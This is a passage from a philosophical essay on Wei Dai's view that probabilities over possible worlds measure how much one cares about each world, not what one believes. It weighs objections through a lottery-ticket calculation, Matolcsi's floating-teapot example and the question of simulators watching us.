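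Dai replied that you don't do this because it isn't what you care about. You also care about worlds where things don't automatically go your way, and you want to make decisions that improve them. For the same reason, you don't change your values so that every outcome has infinite utility.

The critic wasn't satisfied, and asked why he should spend effort on the difficult worlds when there are presumably infinitely many in which he gets what he wants without trying. He also asked why the simple worlds should get special attention, since there are also worlds in which people succeed in proportion to how much of their skin they have painted red.

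Dai asked the critic whether, given conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real, he would put all his money into lottery tickets or behave much as before. If he would behave as before, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple worlds. The critic called this a good point and said he would have to think about it.

Suppose a ticket costs \$2 and wins \$1 million in worlds that have one ten-millionth of the total weight. Buying it is then worth \$0.10 − \$2 = −\$1.90. If the critic moved half of his weight to the winning worlds, buying the ticket would be worth \$499,998. He would then behave differently because, unlike in the redescription of the person with the umbrella, the utilities haven't changed to compensate for the new weights.

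He would also have to care much less about what happens if he loses. As someone explained in the discussion of Garrabrant's view, caring more about the worlds in which you win means that the things you normally value matter less in the worlds where you lose, which is different from wanting to win. A person whose care had shifted in this way would buy tickets and make few plans to feed their children if the tickets lost. Hardly anyone has such values, and you don't acquire them by deciding that it would be nice to win.

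The critic suggested another answer, that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it hadn't worked. But his memories are also compatible with worlds in which wishing has always failed but will start to work tomorrow. He dismisses those worlds because their rules are needlessly complicated. People who treat probabilities as beliefs have to dismiss them for the same reason, so his experience doesn't favour their reading over Dai's.

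Dai's reply works for people with ordinary values, but it doesn't show that someone with very strange values has made a mistake. Matolcsi imagines a person who cares only about worlds in which a teapot floats in the asteroid belt. He would advise them to think more about it and perhaps play with a toddler, but if they still felt the same way, he couldn't prove them wrong. On the belief reading, we could at least tell this person that they have no evidence for the teapot.

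The two readings also differ in whether one person's concern about simulators gives other people a reason for concern. If someone believes, on good evidence, that simulators are probably watching us, the rest of us have a reason to worry about what the simulators want. We have no such reason if that person merely cares more than we do about the worlds in which simulators are watching.
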